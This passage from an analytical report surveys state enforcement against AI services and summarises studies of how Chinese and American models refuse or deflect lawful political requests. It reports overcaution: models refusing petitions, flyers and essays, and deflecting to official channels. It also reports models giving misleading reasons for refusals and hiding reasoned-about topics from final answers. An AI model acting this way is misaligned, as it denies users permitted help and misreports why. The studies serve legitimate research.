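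There is no sign that politics played a part in the prosecution, and many Chinese parents would approve of it. But four years in prison is a heavy sentence compared with the fines in the companion rules of 2026. Another prosecution of this kind followed. *Chinese Court Sentences Six for Using Jailbroken AI* (2026), an AI-written summary in the incident database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes a former game programmer, Zheng, whose team removed a model's safety controls and produced hundreds of thousands of obscene images. A court in Zhejiang province sentenced six people.

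### A campaign against AI services

Most Chinese enforcement happens through campaigns that last a few months. The internet regulator, the CAC, sets the targets, and its local branches and the large platforms carry them out. The first phase of a 2025 campaign dealt with about 3,500 AI products. The next campaign began in April 2026 and was much larger.

The first phase of China's "Qinglang" campaign against AI misuse targeted companies that had not registered their models, had weak filters or did not label AI-generated content, and people who plant false material in training data. By July the authorities had dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps and other AI products, removed over 6 million items and acted against 26,000 accounts, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). They also took down nine open datasets.

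The second phase covered what people make with AI. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) gives the totals as 5.61 million items, 49,000 accounts and some 2,400 websites and apps. The CAC published seven groups of examples:

1. vulgar AI versions of classic novels
2. fake disasters and other false information, including "feudal superstition"
3. imitations of public figures' faces and voices
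4. violent, frightening or vulgar videos
5. videos that harm or degrade children
6. fake accounts run by AI
7. chatbot characters with sexual content

For companies that refused to correct the problems in the last group, the penalties ranged from warnings and fines to closure.

Any government might act against fake rescue footage or videos of child abuse. The inclusion of "superstition" is more revealing, because the state is treating part of Chinese tradition as rubbish. Fortune-telling is among the oldest Chinese customs, and the *Yijing*, a classic of Chinese philosophy, began as a manual for it. Some believers would agree with the state when AI fortune-telling is used to cheat pensioners, and the CAC did mention elderly victims.

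None of the seven groups consists of criticism of the party. But the regulator chose these examples to warn and educate the public, and they cover only a few dozen accounts. It removed more than 11 million items in the two phases, and nobody outside the government can say how many were political.

### A campaign against remixes of the classics

The best example of enforcement on cultural grounds comes from China's broadcasting regulator, the National Radio and Television Administration. People online had been using AI to make characters from well-known television dramas do and say absurd things. *AI 'remix' videos may violate law* (Cao, 2026) describes a grotesque, foul-mouthed version of the Monkey King, the hero of the sixteenth-century novel *Journey to the West*.

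On 1 January 2026 the regulator began a month-long campaign against AI-manipulated videos. The state broadcaster CGTN (2025) reported that the campaign covered dramas based on the Four Great Classical Novels, dramas on historical and revolutionary themes, and portrayals of heroes and role models. According to MLex's *Chinese regulator plans monthlong crackdown on AI-manipulated videos* (2025), the targets included videos that distort the original themes and characters or add graphic violence. The regulator's predecessor had already told video sites in March 2018 to stop carrying parodies of classic works.

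The platforms had to delete the videos, but people kept making them. When the CAC published its examples in September, accounts that had altered *Journey to the West* and *Romance of the Three Kingdoms* came first.

People's Daily (2026), the party's newspaper, made a sensible case for the campaign. It wrote that fans had long recut and redubbed their favourite dramas, and usually knew every line and loved the characters, whereas AI lets people produce mockery that viewers can't tell from the real thing. It said the campaign aimed to guide remixers, not ban them all. Many people who grew up with the Monkey King probably dislike the new version, and the actors and studios also have rights.

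But parody is part of this tradition. In the seventeenth century, Dong Yue wrote a sequel to *Journey to the West* that traps the Monkey King in a baffling dream. *A Chinese Odyssey*, a 1995 Hong Kong comedy that makes him a lovesick bandit, has a devoted following on the mainland. A strict censor could have blocked both works for distorting the character.

The campaign also grouped together two different kinds of material. The Monkey King is a literary character shared by everyone who has read the book, while the heroes of revolutionary drama are mainly part of the Communist Party's account of how it came to power. Since 2021, insulting the memory of such heroes has been punishable by up to three years in prison in China, but there is no similar offence for insulting the Monkey King.

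### Grok in Turkey

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted offensive answers in Turkish on the social network X about President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and about Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, who founded the secular republic in 1923. Prosecutors in Ankara opened an investigation into insults to both men and to religious values. On 9 July a court ordered a block on some of Grok's content, the first such order in Turkey against an AI tool, according to Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025). Yaman Akdeniz, an expert on internet law at Istanbul Bilgi University, said the authorities had based the case on about 50 posts.

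People Matters' *Turkish court blocks Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok* reports that the complaint relied on Law No. 5651, Turkey's main internet law. The investigation rested on criminal laws against insult, which protect the president more strictly than the religious values that officials also cited. Insulting the president carries one to four years in prison, and insulting Atatürk's memory carries up to three. Denigrating the religious values of part of the population carries at most one year, and only if it is likely to disturb public peace.

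The order covered only individual posts. Grok's public answers are posts with their own web addresses, so the court could block them one by one. This did not change the model, which could still generate new insults. The transport minister, Abdulkadir Uraloğlu, said Turkey would ban Grok entirely if necessary. Grok was still available there when Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) appeared on 14 July, and xAI said it was removing inappropriate posts.

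The Turkish government says these laws protect the dignity of the office, and some of the posts may have been simply abusive. Grok was also producing offensive posts in other languages, and that same week xAI removed some that praised Adolf Hitler. But Reuters, citing Turkish media, mentions offensive answers only about Erdoğan and Atatürk, and the claim that Grok insulted religion appears only in the authorities' account.

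Turkish officials had combined complaints about insults to religion and to the state before. In 2022 prosecutors investigated Spotify over playlists that allegedly insulted "religious values and state officials". A devout Turk who votes against Erdoğan has reason to support the religious complaint, but cannot do so without also supporting the complaint about officials.

### Films and series in Russia

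Russia's Federal Law No. 324-FZ, in force since 1 March 2026, bans the distribution of films and other audiovisual works that "discredit" traditional values or promote their rejection. It does not cover chatbots, but it uses the same list of 17 values that the AI law will use to test models. The law gives the Ministry of Culture two ways to act (Bondarev, 2026, *Federal Law No. 324-FZ extends "traditional values" restrictions to online audiovisual content*).

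A film needs a certificate from the ministry before cinemas can show it, and the ministry can refuse, revoke or change that certificate. For works online, anybody can send the ministry a link, and an expert council has 20 working days to review the work. If the council finds a violation, it informs Roskomnadzor, the media regulator, and the platform then has 24 hours to remove the work. In March 2026 the council still had no named members.

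The ministry used the first power within days. On 4 March it refused a certificate to *Nuremberg*, James Vanderbilt's 2025 drama about the trial of the Nazi leaders, for failing to comply with the order that applies the law to certificates. In giving that reason, the ministry named neither a scene it objected to nor a value the film discredited. It is hard to see how a film about convicting Nazis discredits mercy, justice or the family. Officials may have thought that the American film gave the Soviet Union too small a part in the victory and the trial, which would make this a dispute about historical memory.

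Before the law existed, the ministry had already begun to keep Russian films out of cinemas on similar grounds, under a policy that is supposed to defend Russia's culture. In September 2023 it revoked the certificate of *Ayta*, a thriller from Yakutia in Siberia, because the film allegedly contradicted the unity of the peoples of Russia. *Ayta* was part of the lively film industry of the Yakuts, or Sakha, who make films in their own language. The following month the ministry refused a certificate to *Fairy Tale* by Alexander Sokurov, one of the country's most admired directors.

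### The internet in Afghanistan

The Taliban, who have ruled Afghanistan since 2021, restricted internet access itself. They said they were concerned about what people did online, and had earlier complained of pornography and of intimacy between men and women, according to *Taliban's Internet Ban Threatens Afghan Women's Livelihoods And Education*. On 15 September 2025, a spokesman in the northern province of Balkh announced that the Taliban's leader, Hibatullah Akhundzada, had ordered an end to fibre-optic internet there to "prevent vice". No rule other than his order required this. The Record's *Taliban bans fiber-optic internet in several Afghan provinces to curb 'immorality'* reports that the spokesman also said the authorities would build a domestic alternative.

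Over the next two days the cuts spread to at least nine more provinces. Some got their connections back within days, while others got them back only for offices such as banks, consulates and government departments. Measurements in *Taliban Expands Moral Crackdown In Afghanistan* (2025), by the internet outage monitoring project IODA, show that the connection in Herat went down at night for several days in a row.

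At 5 p.m. on 29 September the whole country lost internet and mobile phone service for 48 hours. The Taliban gave no official reason for the cut. Reports that they were replacing worn-out cables came from a false statement, which the Associated Press later corrected. We can therefore be certain of the moral ground for the provincial cuts, but can only suspect it for the national one.

*Out of reach* (2025), a report by the United Nations mission in Afghanistan (UNAMA), draws on interviews with 111 people about the consequences of the phone and internet shutdown. A doctor in Badghis province said that five malnourished children died on the first night because the hospital was short of staff and could not call doctors in. Girls, whom the Taliban bar from school after the sixth grade, lost their online classes. Women who must travel with a male guardian could not phone one. The Taliban's police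 also lost service and sent messages by motorcycle.

We can't tell from these interviews how many people died because of the cut, but they show that it had little to do with vice. A filter against pornography would have been milder, and many Afghan families would have welcomed it. Cutting the cable blocked Quran recitations as well as pornography. It also stopped news from getting out, and one journalist told UNAMA that it "acted as a form of censorship".

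### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

On 10 January 2026, Indonesia became the first country to block the chatbot Grok, whose users were turning photographs of real women and children into sexual images. Malaysia followed a day later. Both countries are more open than China or Afghanistan. Indonesia has competitive elections, and Malaysia is a borderline case.

The two governments described the harm differently. Indonesia's communications minister, Meutya Hafid, called non-consensual sexual deepfakes "a serious violation of human rights, dignity and the safety of citizens" (Ng and Tarigan, 2026, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*). The Malaysian regulator's list of complaints used more traditional moral language, including "obscene", "indecent" and "grossly offensive", according to DW. It also mentioned the lack of consent.

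Indonesia acted under Ministerial Regulation No. 5 of 2020, which gives the government broad power to restrict platforms that fail to control prohibited content, according to the state news agency Antara. Malaysia relied on its Communications and Multimedia Act. Before blocking Grok, it sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January and received two replies, which dealt mainly with how users could report images. Bernama's *Temporary Ban On Grok Effective Today* (2026) reports that the regulator objected that these replies ignored the risks in the tool's design. The regulator called the block temporary and said which safeguards would end it.

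Both blocks on Grok ended quickly. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January, after X confirmed that it had added the safeguards (Bernama, *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok*, 2026). Indonesia restored access on 1 February, conditionally and "under strict supervision", after X gave a written commitment (The Jakarta Post, *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images*, 2026).

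The case for blocking Grok over fake nude images is much stronger than a case about discredited values, because a woman shown in one can say exactly what a user did to her, whatever her religion or politics. The blocks still restricted more than the harmful images, since people also lost Grok's translations and its answers about politics. Britain responded to the same images by opening an investigation and moving to criminalize "nudification" tools.

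The rules can also be used for other purposes. Section 233 of the Malaysian act, which the regulator cited, covers both "obscene" and "grossly offensive" content, so it can protect politicians as well as victims of deepfakes. In 2018 a court used it to convict the artist Fahmi Reza, who had drawn the prime minister, Najib Razak, as a clown.

### Stated grounds and content hit

| Case | Ground officials gave | What people lost |
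|---|---|---|
| Alien Chat, China | Obscenity | The whole app, including the chats without sex |
| AI services campaign, China | Unregistered models, false information, vulgarity, harm to children | Over 16,000 AI products, sites and apps, and 11 million items, mostly unspecified |
| Remix campaign, China | Distortion of classics, revolutionary history and heroes | AI parodies of television dramas |
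| Grok, Turkey | Insults to the president, Atatürk and religion | About 50 posts |
| *Nuremberg*, Russia | Non-compliance with the rules on traditional values | A drama about the trial of Nazi leaders |
| Internet cuts, Afghanistan | Preventing vice, for the provincial cuts | Everything online, and for two days phone calls |
| Grok, Indonesia and Malaysia | Sexual images of real people | The whole chatbot, for 12 days in Malaysia and about three weeks in Indonesia |

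Four of the seven cases involve sexual content: Alien Chat, the campaign against AI services, the Afghan cuts and the blocking of Grok in Southeast Asia. Officials cited religion only in the Turkish case, though the Taliban would also call vice a religious matter. The Turkish case is also the only one in which officials openly punished insults to a living ruler. The remix campaign protected the party's dead heroes, and *Nuremberg* fits none of the three categories.

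The stated reason for enforcement fits the content best in the Alien Chat prosecution, where the court had thousands of obscene chats before it, and worst in Afghanistan. In Turkey it fits reasonably well, but it combines protecting a politician's reputation with protecting other people's faith.

By this count, governments that invoke morals or culture mostly act against sexual content and seldom against criticism. They still punish criticism, but under other laws that need no cultural argument, such as China's ban on inciting subversion and Russia's on "discrediting" the army. For comparison, a 2023 count of Turkey's other blocking by the monitoring group Free Web Turkey, which Global Voices cites, included 14,680 news articles and 5,641 social media posts.

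These seven cases are also not a representative sample. We know about them because a government announced them or journalists noticed them, and governments are more willing to announce that they have jailed a pornographer than that they have silenced a critic. Grok was widely covered because Musk is famous, while the blocking of a small local chatbot might get no coverage at all. None of the cases is from Iran or Vietnam. Both countries have laws that they could use against a chatbot, but we can't infer from the lack of cases here how often they do.

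Much enforcement also produces no order, fine or judgment. A Chinese model that fails its pre-release review never reaches the public, and a developer who adds a word to a filter doesn't have to explain why. Officials can get results merely by making threats, as Uraloğlu did when he raised the possibility of a full ban while planning talks with X.

Bondarev lists cuts that Russian film platforms made before the law on traditional values came into force. The channel TNT cropped drug scenes out of *Anora*, which had won the top prize at Cannes. Two streaming services removed nudity and a mention of suicide from *Burnt by the Sun*, a celebrated 1994 Russian film about Stalin's terror. Another, Amediateka, deleted Volodymyr Zelensky, an actor before he became Ukraine's president, from a Russian series.

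Unlike the first two sets of cuts, which have some connection with morals, the deletion of Zelensky has none. Gazprom-Media, a large Russian media group, has since spent several hundred million roubles on Predicto, an AI system that searches films for scenes that might break the rules. Russian law does not require a platform to tell a film's owners that it has cut the film.

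## What models refuse to say, and whether culture explains it

Researchers study a chatbot's refusals by asking almost the same question many times and changing one detail, because its answers have no original to compare them with, as a cut film does. The details that change the answer are evidence of what the control is for. If it is meant to protect a culture, models should refuse requests that insult a religion, a custom or a revered writer, whoever is in office. Models controlled to protect those in power should instead refuse to criticise a government or help organise protests, mainly when the request concerns the home country.

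### One request, three places

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, September 2026) reports an experiment that changes those details one at a time. The experiment tested four American models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash), four Chinese ones (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6), and two small models with downloadable weights, one from each country.

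Every request came from an imaginary citizen who wanted help with something peaceful and lawful. The citizen either supported or opposed a government policy. Some wanted to organise other people, for example through a petition, a boycott or a one-day strike, and others wanted to research and write something alone. The setting was China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. With 18 policy topics, that made 2 × 2 × 3 × 18 = 216 requests.

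Each request was the same in all three settings except for the names. A request about the minimum wage mentioned Guangzhou and Wuhan in one version, Lyon and Marseille in another, and the invented towns of Riverton and Oakvale in the third. Two AI reviewers judged whether each answer was an open refusal, and their judgments closely matched those of two people on a sample of 480 answers.

These are the refusal rates in English, in percent:

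| Models | Set in China | Set abroad | Invented place | Working alone | Organising others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese | 86.1 | 24.0 | 28.5 | 32.6 | 59.7 |
| Four American | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 15.0 |
| Two small open-weight | 36.8 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 5.6 | 48.6 |

The Chinese models refused most requests set in China and about a quarter of the same requests set abroad. They refused requests set in invented towns at nearly the same rate as those set abroad, so the mention of China, rather than of any place, causes the higher refusal rate. Kimi, for instance, drew up a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers substituted Chinese city names, it declined and pointed the user to official channels.

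The citizen's opinion mattered less than what the citizen wanted to do. These are the Chinese models' refusal rates, in percent, averaged over the three settings:

| | Working alone | Organising others |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the government | 23.6 | 53.7 |
| Opposes the government | 41.7 | 65.7 |

Refusals rose by 15 points when a request opposed the government and by 27 points when it involved organising. The models therefore refused to help with a rally for the government's policy more often than with an essay against it.

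This makes sense if censors care more about stopping people from organizing than about silencing critics. In 2013 the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts showed that China's social media censors left a lot of harsh criticism online but removed posts that might lead people to act together. Protesting is much less dangerous for someone who knows that thousands of others will come, so rulers have most to fear from anything that lets people find one another. Complaints can even help rulers by revealing corrupt officials and failing policies. Even a loyal crowd can turn against the government. The Beijing protests of 1989 began with students mourning Hu Yaobang, a former leader of the Communist Party.

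The Chinese models rarely objected to gatherings as such. Liu and colleagues included 12 requests on subjects such as a charity book drive for a public library, and for these, organising volunteers raised the models' refusals by only 8 points. This counts against the explanation that the models refuse because Chinese tradition values harmony and dislikes public agitation of any kind. It is also hard to think of a tradition that would explain refusing a petition in favour of the minimum wage in Wuhan but not in Lyon.

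The models restricted more kinds of content than the censors of 2013 did. They refused 42 percent of requests from citizens who opposed the government but were working alone. When asked only to classify the requests, three of the four Chinese models correctly labelled solo criticism in 95 percent of cases, so the refusals did not come from mistaking it for political organising. Doubao refused to classify some of the requests, all of which involved political organising in China. The broader refusals are consistent with the incentive that licensing gives companies to block too much, though China's pass marks also limit needless refusals.

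The experiment is less informative about whether Chinese models as a group single out political requests. Liu and colleagues compared 58 political requests with 58 other harmful ones, and the gap between Chinese and American models was 18 points wider for the political requests. But sorting the eight models into two groups at random would produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time, and leaving out GPT-4o and Gemini removed the difference.

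In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) compared Chinese and non-Chinese models on 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused more often and gave shorter, less accurate answers, though the difference was smaller on less sensitive questions. Pan and Xu caution that their study doesn't show that regulation caused the difference.

### Answers in place of refusals

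Liu and colleagues then repeated the experiment in Chinese. Organising had an effect of 29 points, almost the same as in English, but the gap between China and abroad fell from 62 points to about 20. Part of that drop reflects deflections, answers that sent the user to official channels or hedged the help heavily. They made up 23 percent of answers to political requests in Chinese, compared with 2 percent in English. Counting them as failures to help widens the gap again, though not to its English size. The Chinese figures are preliminary because people have not yet checked the cases where the AI reviewers disagreed.

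Counting only refusals would therefore make these models seem freer in Chinese than they are. The pattern also fits the Chinese standard, under which deflecting may be the easiest way to pass.

DeepSeek-R1 makes deflection easier to study because it writes out its reasoning before it answers. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) used this reasoning in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*. In February and March 2025, they asked the model in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from China Digital Times, an organisation that archives articles censored in China.

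DeepSeek gave no answer for only 12 topics, or 1.9 percent. Four produced the error message "Content Exists Risk" and eight produced a blank response. For another 72 topics, about 11 percent, the reasoning was about the topic but the final answer contained none of its keywords. Most of these topics involved criticism of the government or its leaders, or calls for collective action. Neither problem occurred with 20 comparison topics such as global warming and the death of Queen Elizabeth II.

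Counting keywords is crude, since an answer can cover a subject in other words or repeat the keywords without any substance. To see what the answers left out, Qiu and colleagues also gave R1's reasoning to a second model, DeepSeek-V3, and compared its answers with R1's. Words such as "government", "fact" and "transparency" were often missing from R1's answers. But so were "objective" and "dimension", which suggests that V3 was sometimes reviewing the reasoning instead of answering the question. This comparison is therefore weaker evidence than the count of 72.

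A model asked about an image can also avoid the subject by describing it as something else. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) covers nine open-weight models, seven of them Chinese. The researchers used 200 pictures on subjects such as Tibet, Xinjiang and the 2019 Hong Kong protests, along with altered images and questions without a picture, and collected 21,708 answers. Two AI judges marked each answer that promoted the Chinese government's account. One such answer described a column of tanks on a Beijing avenue as a military parade that conveyed "grandeur and national pride".

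Every model did this more often in Chinese than in English, and the overall rates were 16.0 and 5.9 percent. Four generations of Alibaba's Qwen show how the behaviour changed over time:

| Model | Open refusals (%) | Official framing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.0 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.4 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.0 | 21.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.6 | 33.0 |

Like other deflection, this is easy to miss. A search for typical refusal phrases found fewer than 5 percent of the reframed answers.

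However, the four models differ in size and design, and the later ones produce about four times as much text as the first, which leaves more room for official phrases. The judging is also uncertain, since the three human experts often disagreed about what counts as official framing. The AI judges missed more than half of the cases that most of the experts marked, so the true rates may be higher.

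Yang and colleagues tested 52 of the subjects twice, once with a picture and once with only the subject's written name. Official framing appeared in 10 percent of answers when the model saw the picture and 37 percent when it saw the name. A few pictures were so famous that an outline was enough to produce this framing. When the researchers reduced a photograph of the 1989 hunger strike to a silhouette, 9 of 54 answers still had the official framing, while silhouettes of a cat and a child produced none.

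The language of a question may not always affect models' answers in the same direction. Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan's sovereignty, and DeepSeek's chat model passed five in Chinese but only one in English. This is weak evidence because the test had only ten questions and Ko, who scored the answers, is a member of Taiwan's parliament.

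### Cultural and political topics compared

None of these experiments asked a model to insult a religion or a custom, so they test the cultural explanation only indirectly. Qiu and colleagues sorted their topics into twelve groups, and DeepSeek withheld or avoided an answer most often on the legal system, politics and history. It did so less often on the 87 topics about culture, education and society. But the authorities had already censored articles on every topic in the study, so even the cultural ones had some political history.

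In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) used a broader set of topics. They took 401 from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, including several on religion, and added 20 that China censors heavily. Every two weeks in the summer of 2025, they asked models from OpenAI and DeepSeek to repeat Wikipedia passages on these topics. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2 to 3.9 percent, depending on the model. Unlike OpenAI's models, DeepSeek refused at high rates on the 20 topics censored in China.

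There were so few refusals overall that most of the passages on religion must have been accepted. But encyclopedia articles rarely insult anyone, so DeepSeek might still refuse to write a cruel joke about Confucius.

Some filters react to a leader's name even when the question isn't about politics. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) describes a test in which models answered questions about companies' annual reports. Three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned company that makes China's most famous liquor, because the company's report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Such refusals were rare (18 in 23,736 attempts by Chinese models) and had no connection with culture.

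Russian models seem to have a similar domestic focus. According to *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), YandexGPT and GigaChat very often refused in Russian to discuss political figures, most often those born in Russia. Some of these "refusals" only meant that the model didn't recognise the name. The results predate Russia's AI law, so its values clause cannot be the cause.

Developers can build filters specifically for culture. *FanarGuard* (2025) presents one for Arabic models that scores how well an answer fits the region's culture. It gives the lowest score to answers that dismiss Islamic teachings or Middle Eastern norms, or that encourage behaviour widely considered inappropriate in the region. Believers could read these criteria and argue about them.

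But even researchers find it hard to keep politics out of such definitions. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) includes instructions for an AI model that picks out prompts about "Arabic cultural safety". The instructions cover unsafe topics in "cultural, religious, or political contexts", including political conflicts. A company that trained a filter on this definition might block questions about a war on cultural grounds, even if no official had asked it to.

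### State media in the training data

A government can also influence models that it does not license, made by companies it has never contacted. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, traced this route in six studies, which the journal *Nature* published in May. They looked at how favourable models' answers were to a government, not at refusals. Five of the studies are about China:

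1. CulturaX is a public collection of web text for training models. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64 percent, shared long passages with news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. That was about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia.
2. The researchers gave commercial models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of these articles. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases from memory, at least as many as for ordinary web phrases.
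3. Further training on scripted articles made an open-weight model more favourable to the Chinese government.
4. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. For questions about Chinese politics, they judged the answer from the Chinese prompt more favourable to the government 75 percent of the time. For other questions the figure was about 50 percent, as chance would predict.
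5. Commercial models showed the same difference on questions that real users had asked.
6. In 37 countries, the researchers compared answers in the national language with answers in English. The less free a country's press, the more the national-language answers favoured its government.

State text is especially common in documents about politics. As many as 24 percent of the documents that mention certain leaders and party institutions matched state articles. Only 12 percent of all matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded sites such as the *People's Daily* would still leave most of the matching documents in the data.

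The third study is the best evidence of cause, because the researchers controlled the training. They took Llama 2, a Meta model that had been trained on little Chinese text, and trained separate copies on three kinds of it: scripted articles, other state-controlled news on the same subjects and dates, and ordinary web pages. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original almost 80 percent of the time. After 64,000, when asked whether China is an autocracy, it answered that China is a democratic country. The copy trained on ordinary web pages still called China an autocracy.

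All three kinds of text made the model more favourable to the government, and scripted articles had the largest effect. Part of the shift could therefore come from ordinary Chinese people writing warmly about their country, or from censors having already removed less favourable writing. It is harder to explain by culture why scripted articles had a larger effect than other news about the same events.

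The 37-country comparison used only languages with at least 70 percent of their speakers in one country, a rule that included Vietnam, Turkey and Turkmenistan but excluded Russia, Iran and the Arab states. The result is a correlation, and countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways, including how much independent text exists in their languages. The study also relied on an AI judge for scoring.

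Commercial models have changed a great deal since the original tests, so Waight and colleagues repeated three of the studies with current models and reported the results on a companion website. The results held. The correlation between press freedom and pro-government answers was −0.89 across 38 countries, and every current model tested still gave more favourable answers about China's leaders in Chinese than in English.

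These results complicate the complaint that foreign models bring in foreign values. The studies of cultural bias give the complaint some support on marriage and careers. But on politics, an American chatbot tends to describe the Vietnamese government more favorably when questioned in Vietnamese than in English. The government gets this advantage without passing any AI law, because it already controls the newspapers.

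### Protest flyers from ten commercial models

American models also refuse to criticise some governments that have no legal power over the user. The evidence comes from the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026). The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions and is paid for by a trust that Meta funded. In March 2026 it tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

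The Board chose five places that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). For each place, it asked the models for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about a named leader, an office, an institution and the government, as well as yes-or-no opinions and material about violence. It sent every request in English from Australia, repeated it five times and collected 13,524 responses. The Board counted a flyer that praised its target as a refusal, so the refusal figures include some deflection.

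On average, the models refused 34 percent of requests for critical flyers and poems about the restrictive places and 14 percent about the permissive ones. The averages conceal large differences between models (rates in percent):

| Model | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | 30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 30 |
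| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23 | 24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0 | 0 |

Google made both Gemini models in the table, so a company's general attitude to politics cannot fully explain the results. Most models also refused to write flyers more often than poems, which fits the earlier finding about organising. The Board tested each company's underlying model with the cloud providers' extra filters off, so everyday chatbots may behave differently.

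The wording of the refusals was often misleading. Claude Sonnet 4 declined four of five requests for a flyer against President Erdoğan. According to one refusal, the rule "applies to any political figure, regardless of country", but the model wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro declined to produce anything that "critiques the King of Thailand or violates lèse-majesté laws", which ban insulting a monarch. Llama 4 Maverick refused a flyer about Xi Jinping, saying that such material can be "sensitive or illegal in certain jurisdictions, including China". The Board points out that a model's stated reason is not a reliable account of why it refused.

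The five restrictive places have little culture in common. Thailand and Cambodia are mostly Buddhist, Saudi Arabia and Turkey are mostly Muslim, and China's ruling party is officially atheist. But all five punish people for criticising the authorities. The cultural explanation is strongest for Thailand, where many people revere the monarchy and would find a mocking flyer painful. However, Thais can go to prison for up to 15 years for insulting the king, so nobody can find out how many would object to such a flyer if they could speak freely.

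When the Board asked for opinions, the models refused 41 percent of the time for both restrictive and permissive places. When they did answer, they were more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive places, and in 57 percent of those cases their reasoning mentioned risk, compared with 12 percent for permissive places. The DeepSeek models favoured China's authorities in particular. All of V3's answers about them were favourable, as were 84 percent of R1's, but only 2 percent of R1's answers about Turkey were favourable.

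The Board did not try to establish causes, but it suggests that weak and inconsistent differences may come from training data, and that consistent ones are more likely to come from post-training. Its recommendations would help whatever the cause. It says companies should publish how they respond to government requests that affect a model's output, at every stage from training to use, and should have a public policy for demands that conflict with human rights law. When a law or government pressure has shaped an answer, the user should learn which law and which country. Companies should also look for speech restrictions that their models have picked up by accident, and warn the businesses that build products on those models.

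### Four explanations and a test

Deliberate compliance is the simplest explanation for the Chinese models' refusals, since their makers must pass a test of what the models refuse. Some companies may also adjust their models to the market. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) compared how 19 models described 3,991 political figures and found that Chinese models with a domestic focus differed from those with an international focus. But compliance with Chinese rules doesn't explain why American models refused 23 percent of the requests set in China and almost none of the others.

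Training data explains a favourable tone better than it explains a refusal, because a model does not learn to decline requests from newspapers that praise the government. If Chinese text were the main source of the refusals, we would also expect the gap between Chinese and foreign models to be wider for prompts in Chinese than in English, but Liu and colleagues found it was narrower. Still, a model may learn from its training data which subjects are sensitive, and post-training may then turn that into refusals. This would help explain why Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the Board's ten places although it does not punish criticism, since much of what people write about Taiwan describes it as a sensitive subject.

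Caution about users' safety is a more sympathetic explanation. Someone who organises a strike in Shenzhen may go to prison, and a sensible friend might hesitate to help. Such caution would explain the frequent mentions of risk and the refusals to help with pro-government rallies, since an unauthorised gathering can be dangerous whatever its message. It fits less well with refusals to help one person research and write alone. A model could also protect people by explaining the danger and letting them decide.

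Finally, a model may apply one country's laws to users everywhere. It learns from its training text that insulting the Thai king is a crime, and post-training teaches it not to help with crimes, so it applies Thai law to a user in Brisbane. Gemini's refusals seem to fit this explanation. But Gemini 3 Pro also wrote all five flyers against Erdoğan, although Turkey imprisons people for insulting its president, so if models do learn to apply laws in this way, they do it inconsistently.

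These explanations can all be partly true, and different ones may apply to different companies. An extended version of Liu and colleagues' experiment could separate them, because each predicts a different result:

| Explanation | Change to the experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate compliance | Compare a company's models for the home market and for export | The home version refuses more |
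| Training data | Train two copies, one with scripted news and one without, and give both the same post-training | The copy with scripted news refuses more |
| Caution about safety | State that the user and all the readers live in Canada | Refusals fall |
| Laws absorbed as facts | Invent a country, with and without a law against insulting its president | Refusals rise when the law exists |
| Protection of culture | Ask for mockery of a god, a dead poet or a wedding custom, and then of an official | The model refuses the cultural mockery at least as often |

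Only the training-data test requires someone to train a model. Believers and writers could supply the requests for the cultural test, since they know better than a ministry what would offend them.

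## How companies respond: leaving, complying and adapting

When a government wants to control a foreign company's chatbot, the company has three main options: stay out of the country, comply with the local rules (usually with a local partner), or build a version for that country. It can also argue against the rules, as Russian companies did when they got their government to drop much of its 2026 draft law, but a foreign developer rarely has as much influence.

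### Leaving and staying out

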